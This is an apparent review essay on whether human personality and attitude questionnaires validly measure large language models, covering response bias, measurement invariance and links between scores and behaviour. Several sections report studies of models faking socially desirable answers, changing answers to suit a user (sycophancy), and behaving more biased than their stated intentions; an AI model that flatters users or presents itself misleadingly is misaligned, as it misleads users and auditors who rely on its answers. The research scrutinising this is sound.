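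*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* tests the effect of making the trait behind a questionnaire item less obvious. The researchers rewrote "is talkative", for example, as "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The trait an item belonged to explained 49 per cent of the variance in a model's item scores on the original Big Five Inventory and 24 per cent on the rewritten version, with a drop in all eight models. For a questionnaire on values, the drop was smaller (from 53 to 43 per cent) and not statistically significant. Some of the agreement among items therefore seems to depend on obvious trait words. But the rewritten items may also be poorer measures of the traits, which would reduce agreement even without any change in recognition.

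### Why desirable answers look like a trait

Balanced keying can detect a preference for high numbers but not a preference for desirable answers. For example, on an agreeableness test, a test-taker with a trait level of 3.2 and no response bias has a forward mean of 3.2 and a reverse mean of 2.8. If the test-taker tries to look good by agreeing more with items about kindness and less with items about starting quarrels, the forward mean might rise by 0.8 to 4.0 and the reverse mean fall by 0.8 to 2.0. The formulas then give a bias of 0 and a trait level of 4.0, so the entire effect of trying to look good is counted as agreeableness.

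In the equation, *θ* therefore stands for everything that moves answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, whether a disposition, a persona or a wish to impress. Meyer and colleagues recognise this and argue that the bias they found cannot be social desirability.

The same reasoning applies to GPT-4's shift. When Salecha and colleagues worded all the items in the positive direction, the average change was 0.76 points. When they reversed the wording of all the items, it was 0.37. Under the equation, the part common to both versions, which is their average of about 0.57 points, would be a change in trait. The difference between the versions may come from a growing tendency to agree, or from the negations in the reversed items.

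If all models shift towards desirable answers by similar amounts, their average scores change but the differences between models do not. Social desirability could then have a large effect on every model's profile and still contribute little to the variance that Meyer and colleagues analysed. They also presented items one at a time in their main condition, which gives a model the fewest clues that it is taking a test. GPT-4's scores were close to the midpoint under that condition too.

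Models seem to differ somewhat in how strongly they favour desirable answers. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found one dimension that accounted for 47 per cent of the variance in questionnaire scores. Human raters judged how socially desirable it would be to endorse each of 289 items. More desirable items tended to correlate more negatively with the dimension (*r* = −0.39). An item's correlation was also related to whether it described inner experience. A preference for one end of the scale could not produce this pattern alone, because such a preference does not depend on what the items say. But desirability, inner experience and four other properties together explained only 22 per cent of the variation among items.

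Another approach is to ask models to fake. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, play 50 characters with known Big Five profiles. The models completed a questionnaire twice as each character, once when told to be honest and once when told to make a very good impression. With ordinary rating scales, the scores shifted significantly in the desirable direction in all 45 combinations of model and trait.

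The researchers then arranged the same 60 statements in 30 pairs, and the model had to say which statement in each pair described the character better. The two statements concerned different traits but were almost equally desirable, so a model told to look good had little basis for choosing between them. Only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. The pairs recovered the characters' intended profiles somewhat less well, perhaps because 30 comparisons provide less information than 60 ratings. The experiment shows that models can fake on request and that the paired format makes faking harder. The study of batch sizes is better evidence of how much models fake without being asked.

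### Reliable results reconsidered

Some recent studies still report that human tests work well on models. *MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a clinical questionnaire of 567 true-or-false statements, partly because the purpose of its statements is less obvious than in most personality tests. Models played 100 characters, with and without added descriptions of traits such as anxiety or cynicism. Alpha was around 0.8 for most models, about the same as in people. In the large instruction-tuned models, strong descriptions moved the scores in the expected direction 98 to 100 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that the MMPI validly assesses personality traits in language models.

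The shifts are good evidence that content matters, because they come from comparing the same model with and without a description, which would cancel out a constant bias. But the description for severe depression mentions pessimism, guilt and suicidal thoughts, so it almost states the answers, as the shaping prompts of Serapio-García and colleagues did.

The alphas and the differences between models are harder to interpret. The MMPI does check for response bias, using pairs of statements with opposite meanings, and the researchers excluded one model, Falcon 7B Instruct, because it answered "true" 96 per cent of the time. It scored above the average for language models on 13 of the 15 scales for problems such as anxiety, anger and cynicism, and well below average on the two scales that detect an overly favourable self-presentation. This suggests that answering "true" usually raises the score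 on the first group of scales and lowers it on the other two, so a model that habitually answers "true" would appear troubled but candid.

The base version of Qwen2.5-72B has almost the same profile, and may have the same habit in a form too weak to fail the check. Some instruction-tuned models, such as Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, have the opposite profile, with few problems and a very favourable self-presentation. Either a habit of answering "false" or a preference for desirable answers could produce this. Excluding the worst case does not show which explanation is right for the remaining models.

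High stability does not rule out response bias either. When Shao and colleagues tested nine models repeatedly, each model's profiles were so similar that the researchers could identify it from its answers. But Meyer and colleagues found that a model's response bias is also stable within a questionnaire, so a model could be recognisable by its bias alone. The nine models also shared a pattern, which probably has a different explanation. They tended to endorse fairness and care and reject dominance and cruelty, as one would expect if they favour desirable answers.

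Besides excluding models, researchers could use the MMPI's paired statements to estimate how strongly each remaining model leans towards "true" or "false", and then check whether the differences in anxiety or cynicism persist after they remove that bias.

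## Whether the test measures the same thing in models and people

Suppose a model and a person both score 4.0 for agreeableness, and neither score contains any response bias. The scores mean the same thing only if the items relate to agreeableness in the same way in models as in people. Psychologists face this question whenever they translate a questionnaire or use it in a new country, and they usually answer it with factor analysis.

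### How factor analysis tests a questionnaire

Factor analysis starts from the latent-variable equation, in which each answer is a sum:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + noise

The intercept is the average answer to the item at a trait level of zero. Researchers estimate the loadings from the correlations between items. If the answers and the trait all have a standard deviation of 1, and two items have only the trait in common, the correlation between the items is the product of their loadings. Two items with loadings of 0.6 should correlate at 0.36, and two with loadings of 0.25 at about 0.06.

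In an exploratory factor analysis, researchers use the correlations to determine which items go together. In a confirmatory factor analysis, they specify this beforehand, for example by requiring the items about talking to load on extraversion and nothing else. They then estimate the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations and check how much error remains.

This method can distinguish the two four-item tests that Cortina used to show the limits of alpha, which is the same for both. In one test, all the items correlate equally, and a single trait with loadings of about 0.55 reproduces all six correlations. In the other, the items form two separate pairs, and no set of loadings on a single trait reproduces the correlations.

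Researchers summarise the fit with indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the proposed structure with one in which all the items are unrelated, and 1 is a perfect fit. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining error, adjusted for the complexity of the structure, and 0 is best. Researchers commonly require a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06.

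### Measurement invariance and its weaker forms

Sühr and colleagues take their definition of measurement invariance from a 1993 paper by William Meredith. A test is invariant if, for every trait level *ξ* and every group *g*,

*F*(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ*)

where *X* stands for the answers and *F* for their probability distribution. In other words, once we know a test-taker's trait level, learning that it is a model and not a person tells us nothing more about how it will answer.

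Here is an invented case in which this fails. An agreeableness item asks whether the test-taker is helpful to others. Its loading is 0.8 in both groups, but its intercept is 3.2 for people and 3.8 for models, because developers train models to present themselves as helpful. Take a person and a model with the same trait level, 0.5. Leaving out noise, their answers are

person: 3.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 3.6

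model: 3.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 4.2

Anyone who assumed equal intercepts would conclude that the model's trait level is 0.75 units higher (0.6/0.8), although the two levels are equal. Unequal loadings also distort comparisons. If the loading were 0.8 for people and 0.2 for models, a one-unit difference in agreeableness would produce a difference of 0.8 points on the item between two people but only 0.2 between two models, so models would look more alike than they are.

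Meredith's definition is strict, and some comparisons require only weaker conditions. Researchers therefore test a series of levels, each adding a requirement to the one before.

| Level | What must be equal in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items load on which trait | Only the general structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How much the trait varies, and how it relates to other traits |
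| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average trait levels |
| Residual | Also the variance of the noise | Ordinary test scores |

The claim that a chatbot is more agreeable than the average person therefore needs at least scalar invariance.

Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025) show how the procedure works in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*. They had GPT-4o mini impersonate 331 British adults, matched by age and gender to real respondents in a survey of how competent people feel with digital technology. They analysed both sets of answers together, adding the requirements one at a time. The CFI was 0.953 when the groups shared only the general structure, 0.937 with equal loadings, 0.906 with equal intercepts and 0.819 with equal noise. By the rule they used, a level holds only if the CFI falls by no more than 0.010. Equal loadings narrowly failed this test and equal intercepts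 clearly failed it, so these data don't justify comparing the average confidence of real and simulated respondents.

### Personality tests on the models of 2023 and 2024

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old. (Dorner was the first author of the original version, so citations of "Dorner et al. (2023)" refer to the same study.) Each model answered the BFI-2, a 60-item revision of the Big Five Inventory, in the roles of 100 characters from PersonaChat, the dataset that Serapio-García and colleagues also used. The table shows the results when the whole questionnaire was in one conversation. The CFI was even lower when each item had its own conversation.

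| Test-takers | Alpha | CFI, one trait at a time | CFI, all five traits | RMSEA, all five traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

Llama 2 has the highest alpha but the worst fit, so its high alpha is not evidence that the items measure the intended traits. The researchers found that all three models tended to agree with both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, which is one likely cause of Llama 2's poor fit. GPT-4 did better, with items for a single trait fitting together about as well as they do in people, but the relations between items for different traits did not follow the expected structure.

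The fit for the human answers was also well below 0.95, but it became acceptable or nearly so once the statistical model included three narrower facets of each trait and a general tendency to agree. For the language models' answers, the software could not find a solution to this more detailed statistical model.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models. The researchers estimated 1,770 correlations from only 100 characters, and fit indices tend to look worse when there are few test-takers and many items. The human figures for all five traits also come from a different questionnaire and a far larger sample. But sampling error is unlikely to explain a CFI as low as 0.32, and the exploratory analysis also failed to separate the items into five groups. No model's answers fitted the human structure on their own, so the comparison failed at the configural level and the researchers could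 not go on to compare loadings and intercepts.

In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave 365 people and three GPT models the 60-item HEXACO questionnaire and a 42-item questionnaire on dark traits such as psychopathy and sadistic cruelty. Instead of assigning personas, they ran each model about 400 times at varying temperatures. The expected HEXACO structure had a mediocre fit in people (a CFI of 0.75). The analysis produced impossible correlations between traits (above 1) for GPT-3.5 Turbo and no solution for GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, so the researchers had to leave it out. When they let the data determine the factors, the largest factor in both remaining models consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items.

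They also worked out what they would have concluded from the scores alone. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored significantly higher than people on sadistic cruelty, which could suggest a safety problem. But its dark-trait scores correlated positively with its scores for honesty and humility, at about 0.4, whereas in people these correlations were between −0.33 and −0.57. It is more plausible that the model's answers measure neither trait than that the model is both more honest and more cruel. For GPT-4, the correlations were weakly negative, so a researcher who checked only their direction would have wrongly taken them as support for the test.

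Peereboom and colleagues suggest that the traits may not exist in these models. Their design can't show this, because the runs differ only through the randomness of sampling. Even if a model had a very stable personality, its runs would differ only by noise, and there is no reason for noise to form the six HEXACO traits. They recognise the difficulty, but argue that honesty and the dark traits should still be negatively correlated if a model resembles one individual. However, correlations across one test-taker's repeated answers need not match the correlations between people. For example, people who type faster tend to make fewer mistakes, because they have had more practice, yet any one person makes more mistakes when typing faster.

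The same problem affects an example in Sühr and colleagues' later position paper. They gave GPT-4 the BFI-2 in 100 runs and examined the item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Its loading on open-mindedness was 0.25, compared with 0.60 in people, so the trait accounted for about 6 per cent of the variance in GPT-4's answers and 36 per cent in people's. But 18 of the 60 items had no variance, and the rest of the variation came from chance and from earlier answers in the same conversation. The result shows that the human loadings don't describe how GPT-4's answers vary between runs, but it provides little evidence about how GPT-4 differs from other models.

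### Simulated respondents

Asking a model to answer as different characters is a better test of whether it can stand in for a human sample. In *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer the 44-item Big Five Inventory as 150 PersonaChat characters and as 1,000 real respondents to a BBC survey. The descriptions of the real respondents were mostly demographic facts such as age, education and income. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 123,828 people.

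With the PersonaChat characters, most of GPT-4's loadings were similar to the human ones, except for neuroticism, where all but one were below 0.40. With the demographic descriptions, GPT-4's answers were so entangled that the analysis failed. GPT-3.5's results were no better. Its RMSEA was 0.06, the same as in people, but most of its loadings were below 0.50. Psychometricians call this the reliability paradox. If the items hardly correlate, a factor model that predicts low correlations will make only small errors, and so will fit well even though the data are poor. Researchers therefore need to read a fit index together with the loadings.

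Serapio-García co-wrote both this study and the more favourable one on 18 models, and their results are compatible. A model can apply the description "is usually very shy" to each extraversion item, but it can infer very little about those items from a description of a 45-year-old with a degree and two children. Age and education are only weakly related to personality in people too, so the poor match with individual respondents is unsurprising. The lack of structure is a more serious failure, because a good simulation would have produced the personality differences that demographics don't determine.

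Later studies give models more information. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built "digital twins" by putting a person's answers to other surveys into the prompt. They used newer models, including Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and an analysis that groups items by their connections in a network instead of fitting latent variables. In one dataset, Gemma 4's twins reproduced the five groups of items found in the human data whatever information they received, and the other three models' twins did so under some conditions. But the loadings were never fully equal between twins and people. They differed significantly for more than half of the items and were often higher in the twins, which suggests that the twins' answers followed the trait more closely than real people's answers do.

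In another dataset, even the human answers did not separate cleanly into the Big Five, with agreeableness, openness and neuroticism partly mixed. The loadings of people and twins differed for fewer than half of the items. The newer results are clearly better than those from 2023. The structure is roughly human in many cases, although the loadings are still unequal in nearly all of them. Richer prompts may explain as much of the improvement as better models do, since twins given only demographic facts did worse.

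A model's structure can also resemble the human one by chance. *Plausible but Not Valid* compares the loadings of 37 models with those of Lithuanian employees, using a coefficient that is 1 when two sets of loadings have the same pattern. It also shuffles the items to see how high the coefficient would be by chance. On a questionnaire about work engagement, 10 of the 37 models did no better than the shuffled versions. When every item has a high loading, almost any two sets of loadings will look alike.

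The best result for simulation comes from Cipriani and colleagues. They wrote items for two new scales and, reversing the usual order, chose the final items and structure from GPT-4o mini's answers before testing about 300 people. The structure was therefore a real prediction. For a nine-item scale of shame, guilt and impostor feelings about using AI, it fitted the human answers well (a CFI of 0.963), and both new scales reached scalar invariance. However, the paper's summary that configural and metric invariance were "consistent" across the four studies is too generous. An existing scale about noticing climate change failed at every level of invariance, and the scale for digital technology fell short on equal loadings, which metric invariance requires. The simulated answers also varied much less than real ones in both of those studies.

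### What differences between models have in common

None of these studies treats each model as one test-taker to find out what distinguishes models from each other. Plisiecki and colleagues did this with 50 models and 45 questionnaires. One dimension accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance in questionnaire scores, and the next two accounted for 12.0 and 6.8 per cent. Of the 45 scores, 32 correlated with the main dimension at more than 0.50 in either direction, and the correlations exceeded 0.90 for questionnaires on empathy, mindfulness and difficulties with emotions. Questionnaires designed to measure quite different things therefore mostly ranked the models in a similar way.

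The researchers think the dimension reflects both social desirability and how readily a model attributes experiences to itself. To test the second part, they asked the models to answer as a typical human. The items on which the models then disagreed less, such as those about mental imagery and inner speech, were closely connected with the dimension, and a score that gave these items more weight correlated with it at 0.86. This fits their interpretation, since a model that won't claim to have an inner voice may still say that people usually do.

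The 47.1 per cent is not evidence of a general factor of machine personality, because the study first reduced each questionnaire to the one pattern of answers on which models differed most, which leaves out any further traits in the questionnaire. The study also had no human sample, so it doesn't show how much smaller the dimension would be in people. But it gives a reason why loadings might differ between models and people. If an item about worrying mainly distinguishes models that claim feelings from models that don't, answers to it vary for a different reason than they do among people.

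### The charge of an "ontological error"

In a position paper revised in May 2026, Sühr and colleagues argue from such results that inferring human traits from a model's scores on human tests is an "ontological error". They compare it to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero would not mean that it had died.

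The argument combines a statistical objection, population mismatch, with a conceptual one, construct mismatch. Invariance tests can reveal population mismatch by checking whether the human loadings and intercepts also hold for models. But equal loadings would not rule out construct mismatch. A model trained on many descriptions of extraverts could reproduce the human loadings when it plays human characters, even if extraversion described its own behaviour poorly.

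Sühr and colleagues also argue that human-looking averages are weak evidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, the human averages for the Big Five in one reference sample were between 2.89 and 3.66, so even random answers, which average 3, come close. Following Meehl, they argue that a good test of a theory puts it at serious risk of being refuted, which a comparison of averages doesn't do. Researchers can say that the model has a human personality if the averages match and an unusual one if they don't. They mention a similar case in image recognition, where maps meant to show which parts of an image a network used seemed convincing until researchers obtained similar maps from networks with random weights.

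The criticism of average scores is right, but "ontological error" is too strong. The paper defines this error as interpreting the scores as human traits without revalidating the test for models. That is a mistake about evidence, which new evidence could correct. The robot arm example makes the case look easier than it is, because we know independently that the arm has no heart. Whether a language model has anything like agreeableness depends partly on what agreeableness is. If it is only a stable tendency to behave in certain ways, a model might have it.

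### Replies from research on simulation

Invariance often fails between groups of people too, so Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* that it is unreasonable to demand it of a simulation. In one comparison they cite across countries, the CFI for extraversion and openness was generally below 0.90. In another, covering 12 East Asian and Northern European countries, full invariance was hard to achieve, though comparisons were possible after adjustments for some of the items. A third questionnaire reached only configural invariance across cultures.

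This is a good objection to fixed thresholds. The human samples in the studies above would fail them too, with CFIs of 0.71 and 0.75, so it is more useful to measure how far the models fall below people on the same questionnaire. But the objection doesn't make the models' scores any more comparable. When intercepts differ between two countries, careful psychologists stop comparing the countries' averages or adjust for the items responsible.

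Bai and colleagues go further and call such fit tests, including confirmatory factor analysis, "trivial and irrelevant" when the aim is to simulate people. They want to know whether simulations are improving, not whether a model has a personality of its own. They prefer to check whether traits change with age in a simulated population as they do in human surveys, and find that the match improves as the character descriptions become more detailed.

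Fit indices can still show improvement. The CFI for all five traits was 0.32 for Llama 2 and 0.58 for GPT-4, and the more recent twins came closer to the human structure. The age curves also depend on invariance. Comparing the average agreeableness of real and simulated 60-year-olds requires equal intercepts. Comparing only whether the curves rise or fall is safer, since a constant difference in intercepts would cancel out.

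How much invariance matters to a simulation depends on its use. A company estimating roughly what share of customers would favour a product needs only the right distribution of answers to one question. A psychologist studying how anxiety relates to job satisfaction needs the right relations between answers to different questions. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) criticises earlier evaluations of simulated respondents for scoring each question separately, which doesn't test those relations.

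### What failed invariance proves

When invariance fails, we can't compare the scores of the two groups as if they measured the same trait. Questionnaire scores alone then can't support statements such as "GPT-4 is more conscientious than 80 per cent of people". A ranking of chatbots by agreeableness can fail for the same reason, because the response bias that Meyer and colleagues measured differs from model to model, which amounts to different intercepts.

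The poor fit has at least three possible explanations, and a fit index can't distinguish between them. Models may have the Big Five traits but the items may not suit them, just as a bad translation can spoil a questionnaire for people whose personalities are like anyone else's. Models may instead have stable traits that divide up differently from the Big Five, or they may have no stable traits at all. Sühr and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their results leave open whether models have something we could describe as personality.

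Passing the test would not show that a questionnaire measures the same thing in models and people either. *Plausible but Not Valid* compares 37 language models with a Gaussian copula, a statistical formula that has no personality but generates random answers with roughly the same distributions and correlations as a human sample. On an overall score for similarity to human data, which covers correlations, reliability and factor structure, the copula scored 0.82 and the best model scored 0.81.

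## Whether questionnaire answers predict behaviour

A test can be useful even if nobody knows what it measures, as with the block-sorting test for selecting workers. A questionnaire that measures something different in models than in people might likewise help a company predict how a chatbot will behave, which is what matters to most users of scores. A hospital, for example, wants to know whether a chatbot will give way when a patient insists on the wrong dose, and cares about the chatbot's agreeableness only insofar as it helps predict this.

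### What counts as good prediction

Even in people, personality predicts single actions poorly. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, cite research in which the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20. Stated intentions predict behaviour better. A 2001 meta-analysis by Armitage and Conner found a correlation of about 0.47 between intending to do something and doing it.

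If scores and behaviour follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.20 means that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher trait score will show more of the behaviour 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. At a correlation of 0.47, the figure is 66 per cent.

Traits are supposed to show across many situations, so they predict average behaviour better than single actions. If each of 20 behaviours correlates with extraversion at 0.20 and with each of the others at 0.10, their average correlates with extraversion at about 0.53. A questionnaire for language models whose scores correlated at 0.20 with behaviour on one task would therefore do as well as one for people, but detecting such a weak correlation takes a lot of data.

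### Personality scores and behavioural tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested 12 instruction-tuned models, six with at most 8 billion parameters and six much larger ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models completed the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. They also did four kinds of task adapted from psychology:

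- For risk-taking, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over. Each card could earn points, but a loss card wiped out the gains and added a penalty.
- For implicit bias, it assigned pleasant and unpleasant words to one of two social groups, such as Black and white people.
- For honesty, it answered factual questions, rated its confidence, and rated its confidence again on seeing its answer. The researchers measured how well the confidence matched the accuracy and how consistent the two ratings were.
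- For sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw the dilemma again with a user's opposite opinion. The researchers counted how often it changed its answer.

The researchers used human studies to predict the direction of each relation between a trait and a task, for example that models scoring higher on self-regulation would take fewer risks. About 24 per cent of the relations were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of the significant ones were in the predicted direction, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

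A relation in the "wrong" direction could still help predict behaviour if it were the same for every model, but the patterns differed between small and large models and between model families. Some large models did better, with the right direction for 64 per cent of relations in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 per cent in GPT-4o and 82 per cent in Qwen3-235B. Only the figure for Qwen3-235B was clearly above 50 per cent, and with 12 models there is roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one would do that well by luck.

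The percentages for single models are less informative than they look. The researchers ran each model 27 times, with small changes to its standing instructions and temperature, and gave the questionnaires and tasks in separate conversations. The differences in one model's trait scores across these runs may be mostly noise, as with the repeated runs that Peereboom and colleagues analysed. In their later study, Kocielnik and colleagues gave each model the BFI twice under each combination of settings, and a model's two sets of scores correlated at only 0.01 to 0.10, depending on the trait. Differences that don't recur on the same questionnaire can't predict much about behaviour in another conversation.

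Personas produce larger differences, so they are a better test. Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, then tested whether they could tell from the scores which models had received this prompt. In their main example, a rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model had the agreeable persona by about 50. The same rise in sycophancy multiplied the odds by only 1.03. Across three ways of writing the persona, its link with sycophancy was weak and inconsistent. A persona high in self-regulation also changed the questionnaire answers but had no significant effect on risk-taking. Personas can affect what a model writes, as Serapio-García and colleagues found with social media posts, but here they barely affected its choices.

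### Asking about one specific action

Kocielnik and colleagues, largely the same team, suspected that the Big Five was too broad to predict behaviour, so they used the Theory of Planned Behavior instead. In this theory, a person's behaviour follows from an intention, which depends on whether the person thinks the action is good (attitude), feels expected to do it (subjective norm) and feels able to do it (perceived behavioural control).

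Every item in such a questionnaire specifies an action, its target, its context and its time. A Big Five item might ask whether the test-taker worries a lot, whereas an item for the card task asks whether the model intends to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently over the next 20 rounds. For each task, the researchers wrote items about two policies, such as following a loss-averse or a gain-seeking strategy, or judging independently or deferring to the user when uncertain. Each model rated both policies in separate runs.

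They tested 11 models, all of which are now more than a year old, on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. The design varied three things:

- the questionnaire (Big Five or planned behaviour)
- the conversation (questionnaire and task together or in separate conversations)
- the source of variation between runs (27 combinations of settings, or 30 personas such as a former Olympic discus thrower)

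The prompts did not tell the models to act consistently with their answers. For each model, the researchers correlated how strongly it endorsed a policy with how closely its behaviour matched that policy. They averaged these correlations across models.

Within one conversation and with varied settings, the average was 0.40 over the three tasks that the researchers consider voluntary (honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking). The Big Five predicted almost nothing, and the better of the two traits chosen for each of these tasks reached only 0.06 or 0.07. Three of the 88 combinations of model, task and trait were significant, fewer than the roughly four expected by chance. On the new questionnaire, the models' averages over all four tasks ranged from −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

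The next table shows the results of moving the new questionnaire to a separate conversation. The last column is the correlation, across matched settings, between a model's behaviour in the two kinds of conversation.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Stability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
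| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The relation between questionnaire answers and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy and weakened somewhat for honesty. For implicit bias, it was negative throughout and changed little. Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive average across conversations. Qwen3-235B, the best model in the earlier study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

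### Priming and common causes

The researchers distinguish two reasons why a model's answers and behaviour might agree. A stable property acquired in training may shape both, in which case they should agree even when the questionnaire and the task are in separate conversations. Alternatively, the questionnaire may prime the behaviour because its text is still in the context when the model does the task.

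The evidence for priming is strong for sycophancy. The models' questionnaire answers were fairly stable between the two kinds of conversation (0.59), but their behaviour changed completely. The averages below show how much an earlier questionnaire affected their behaviour.

| Questionnaire earlier in the conversation | Answers changed to suit the user | Cards turned over |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 8.9 |
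| Big Five | 17% | 13.2 |
| Independent judgement, or loss-averse strategy | 0% | 8.1 |
| Deferring to the user, or gain-seeking strategy | 43% | 18.9 |

Answering questions about independent judgement eliminated sycophancy on this task, although nobody had told the models to be independent. Even the Big Five questionnaire, which mentions neither users nor moral dilemmas, reduced it by more than two thirds. An auditor who gives a model a questionnaire and then tests it for sycophancy in the same conversation could therefore badly underestimate how sycophantic it is in normal use.

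To see which mechanism dominates in each task, Kocielnik and colleagues compared how much the choice of policy shifted the answers and the behaviour. It shifted behaviour about eight times as much as answers for sycophancy, but answers about four times as much as behaviour for implicit bias. The more the choice of policy shifted answers relative to behaviour in a task, the stronger the correlation between the two across conversations, whether positive or negative. This pattern held across all four tasks, but with so few tasks, a perfect ordering would arise by chance once in 24 times.

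The evidence for a common cause is weaker because of how the researchers calculated the correlations. In separate conversations, the behavioural task doesn't mention a policy, so they had to compare the same kind of behaviour with both policies. A model could be equally biased in every run, with its behaviour always scoring 0.8 for matching the "fast, intuitive" policy and 0.2 for matching the "unbiased" policy. If it always rates its intention to be unbiased at 6 out of 7 and its intention to be fast and intuitive at 3, the correlation is −1, even though its ratings and behaviour never change.

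In the researchers' plots, the results for every task except risk-taking fall into two clusters, one for each policy, with little relation inside a cluster. The figure of −0.66 therefore means that models endorse the unbiased policy but sort words in a biased way. It doesn't support the researchers' stronger claim that models with a higher intention to avoid bias show more bias.

Comparing the models' correlation of 0.40 with the human figure of 0.47 is also misleading, because the human figure comes from people who differ in their intentions towards the same action, while the models' figure comes largely from comparing each model's responses to two policies. The 0.40 suggests that models tend to endorse the policy they then follow, but it doesn't show that the questionnaire could identify the more sycophantic of two models.

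Honesty offers the best evidence that questionnaire answers and behaviour have a common cause, because the relation between them was positive and mostly persisted when the conversation changed. But most of this relation comes from three models with correlations between 0.86 and 0.97, and seven of the others were at 0.15 or below. The two honesty policies (reporting calibrated confidence and keeping confidence stable) also aren't opposites, and the researchers call this result provisional.

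Personas did not restore the lost relations. In separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy rose only from −0.07 to 0.09, and the one for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38. The personas did make the questionnaire answers more stable, most of all for openness, where the correlation between repeated tests rose from 0.01 to 0.61. Once openness was stable, it correlated with risk-taking at 0.21 within a conversation, about the usual figure for people. This is one result among many, but it suggests that the researchers overstate their findings when they conclude that the Big Five "does not predict at all" in their design. Most of the personas were occupations or hobbies, and there is no obvious reason why a discus thrower should be more or less sycophantic than a bus driver, which makes the lack of an effect on behaviour less surprising.

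### Sexism, racism and morality

Someone choosing between chatbots needs to know whether a model that scores higher on a questionnaire also shows more of the corresponding behaviour. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* examines this by treating each model as one test-taker. Jung and colleagues gave 17 models established scales designed for people, covering sexism, racism and moral values, and compared the scores of 16 of the models with their behaviour in everyday tasks.

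To measure sexism, the researchers had the models write reference letters for men and women with the same ages and occupations, then counted stereotyped words. To measure racism, they had the models recommend neighbourhoods in ten American cities to users who said they were Black or white, then compared how prosperous the recommended areas were. To measure moral values, they had the models give advice on dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the advice supported the value in question.

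The scales correlated with each other as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores, for example, with a correlation of 0.47. But none of the scales predicted behaviour well. Their correlations with behaviour were weakly positive at best, and those for sexism and racism were negative, so models that scored lower on these two scales tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism but wrote the most stereotyped letters of the 16 models.

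Sixteen models are too few to establish how strong the relation is. With a sample that small, a correlation has to be about 0.5 in either direction to be clearly different from zero, so the study could easily miss a relation as weak as the 0.20 found in humans. The same limit applies to the encouraging correlations between the scales, which were all below 0.5.

The behavioural measures also have problems. The list of stereotypically female words used to score the letters includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so a letter about a woman will usually score as more stereotyped whatever it says about her. The housing task is a better measure because the models differed a lot on it. Gemma 3 1B treated Black and white users almost the same, with a gap of 0.01 on the researchers' index of neighbourhood prosperity. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap grew steadily with model size, from 0.86 to 3.21.

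This growth suggests another reason for the negative correlation. A model can steer people by race only if it has learned the racial makeup of neighbourhoods, and larger models have learned more. They are probably also better at recognising and rejecting racist statements. Differences in ability could then explain why the models that sound less racist steer people by race more, without any direct link between their answers and their recommendations. A company that relied on the questionnaire would still choose the wrong model.

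### Users' impressions

A model's personality score can also be compared with the personality people perceive in it. *From Prompts to Constructs* summarises evidence that the agreement varies with the setting. When users worked on a task with a chatbot, its self-reported personality was mostly only weakly related to the personality they perceived and to the quality of the interaction. When models with assigned personalities wrote creative stories, their questionnaire scores matched the assigned profiles and correlated to varying degrees with the traits that human readers perceived.

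The difference may arise because a story gives a model much more room to express a persona than a request to plan a trip. If so, a questionnaire might be a reasonable check on a character in a game but a poor guide to how users will experience a customer service assistant.

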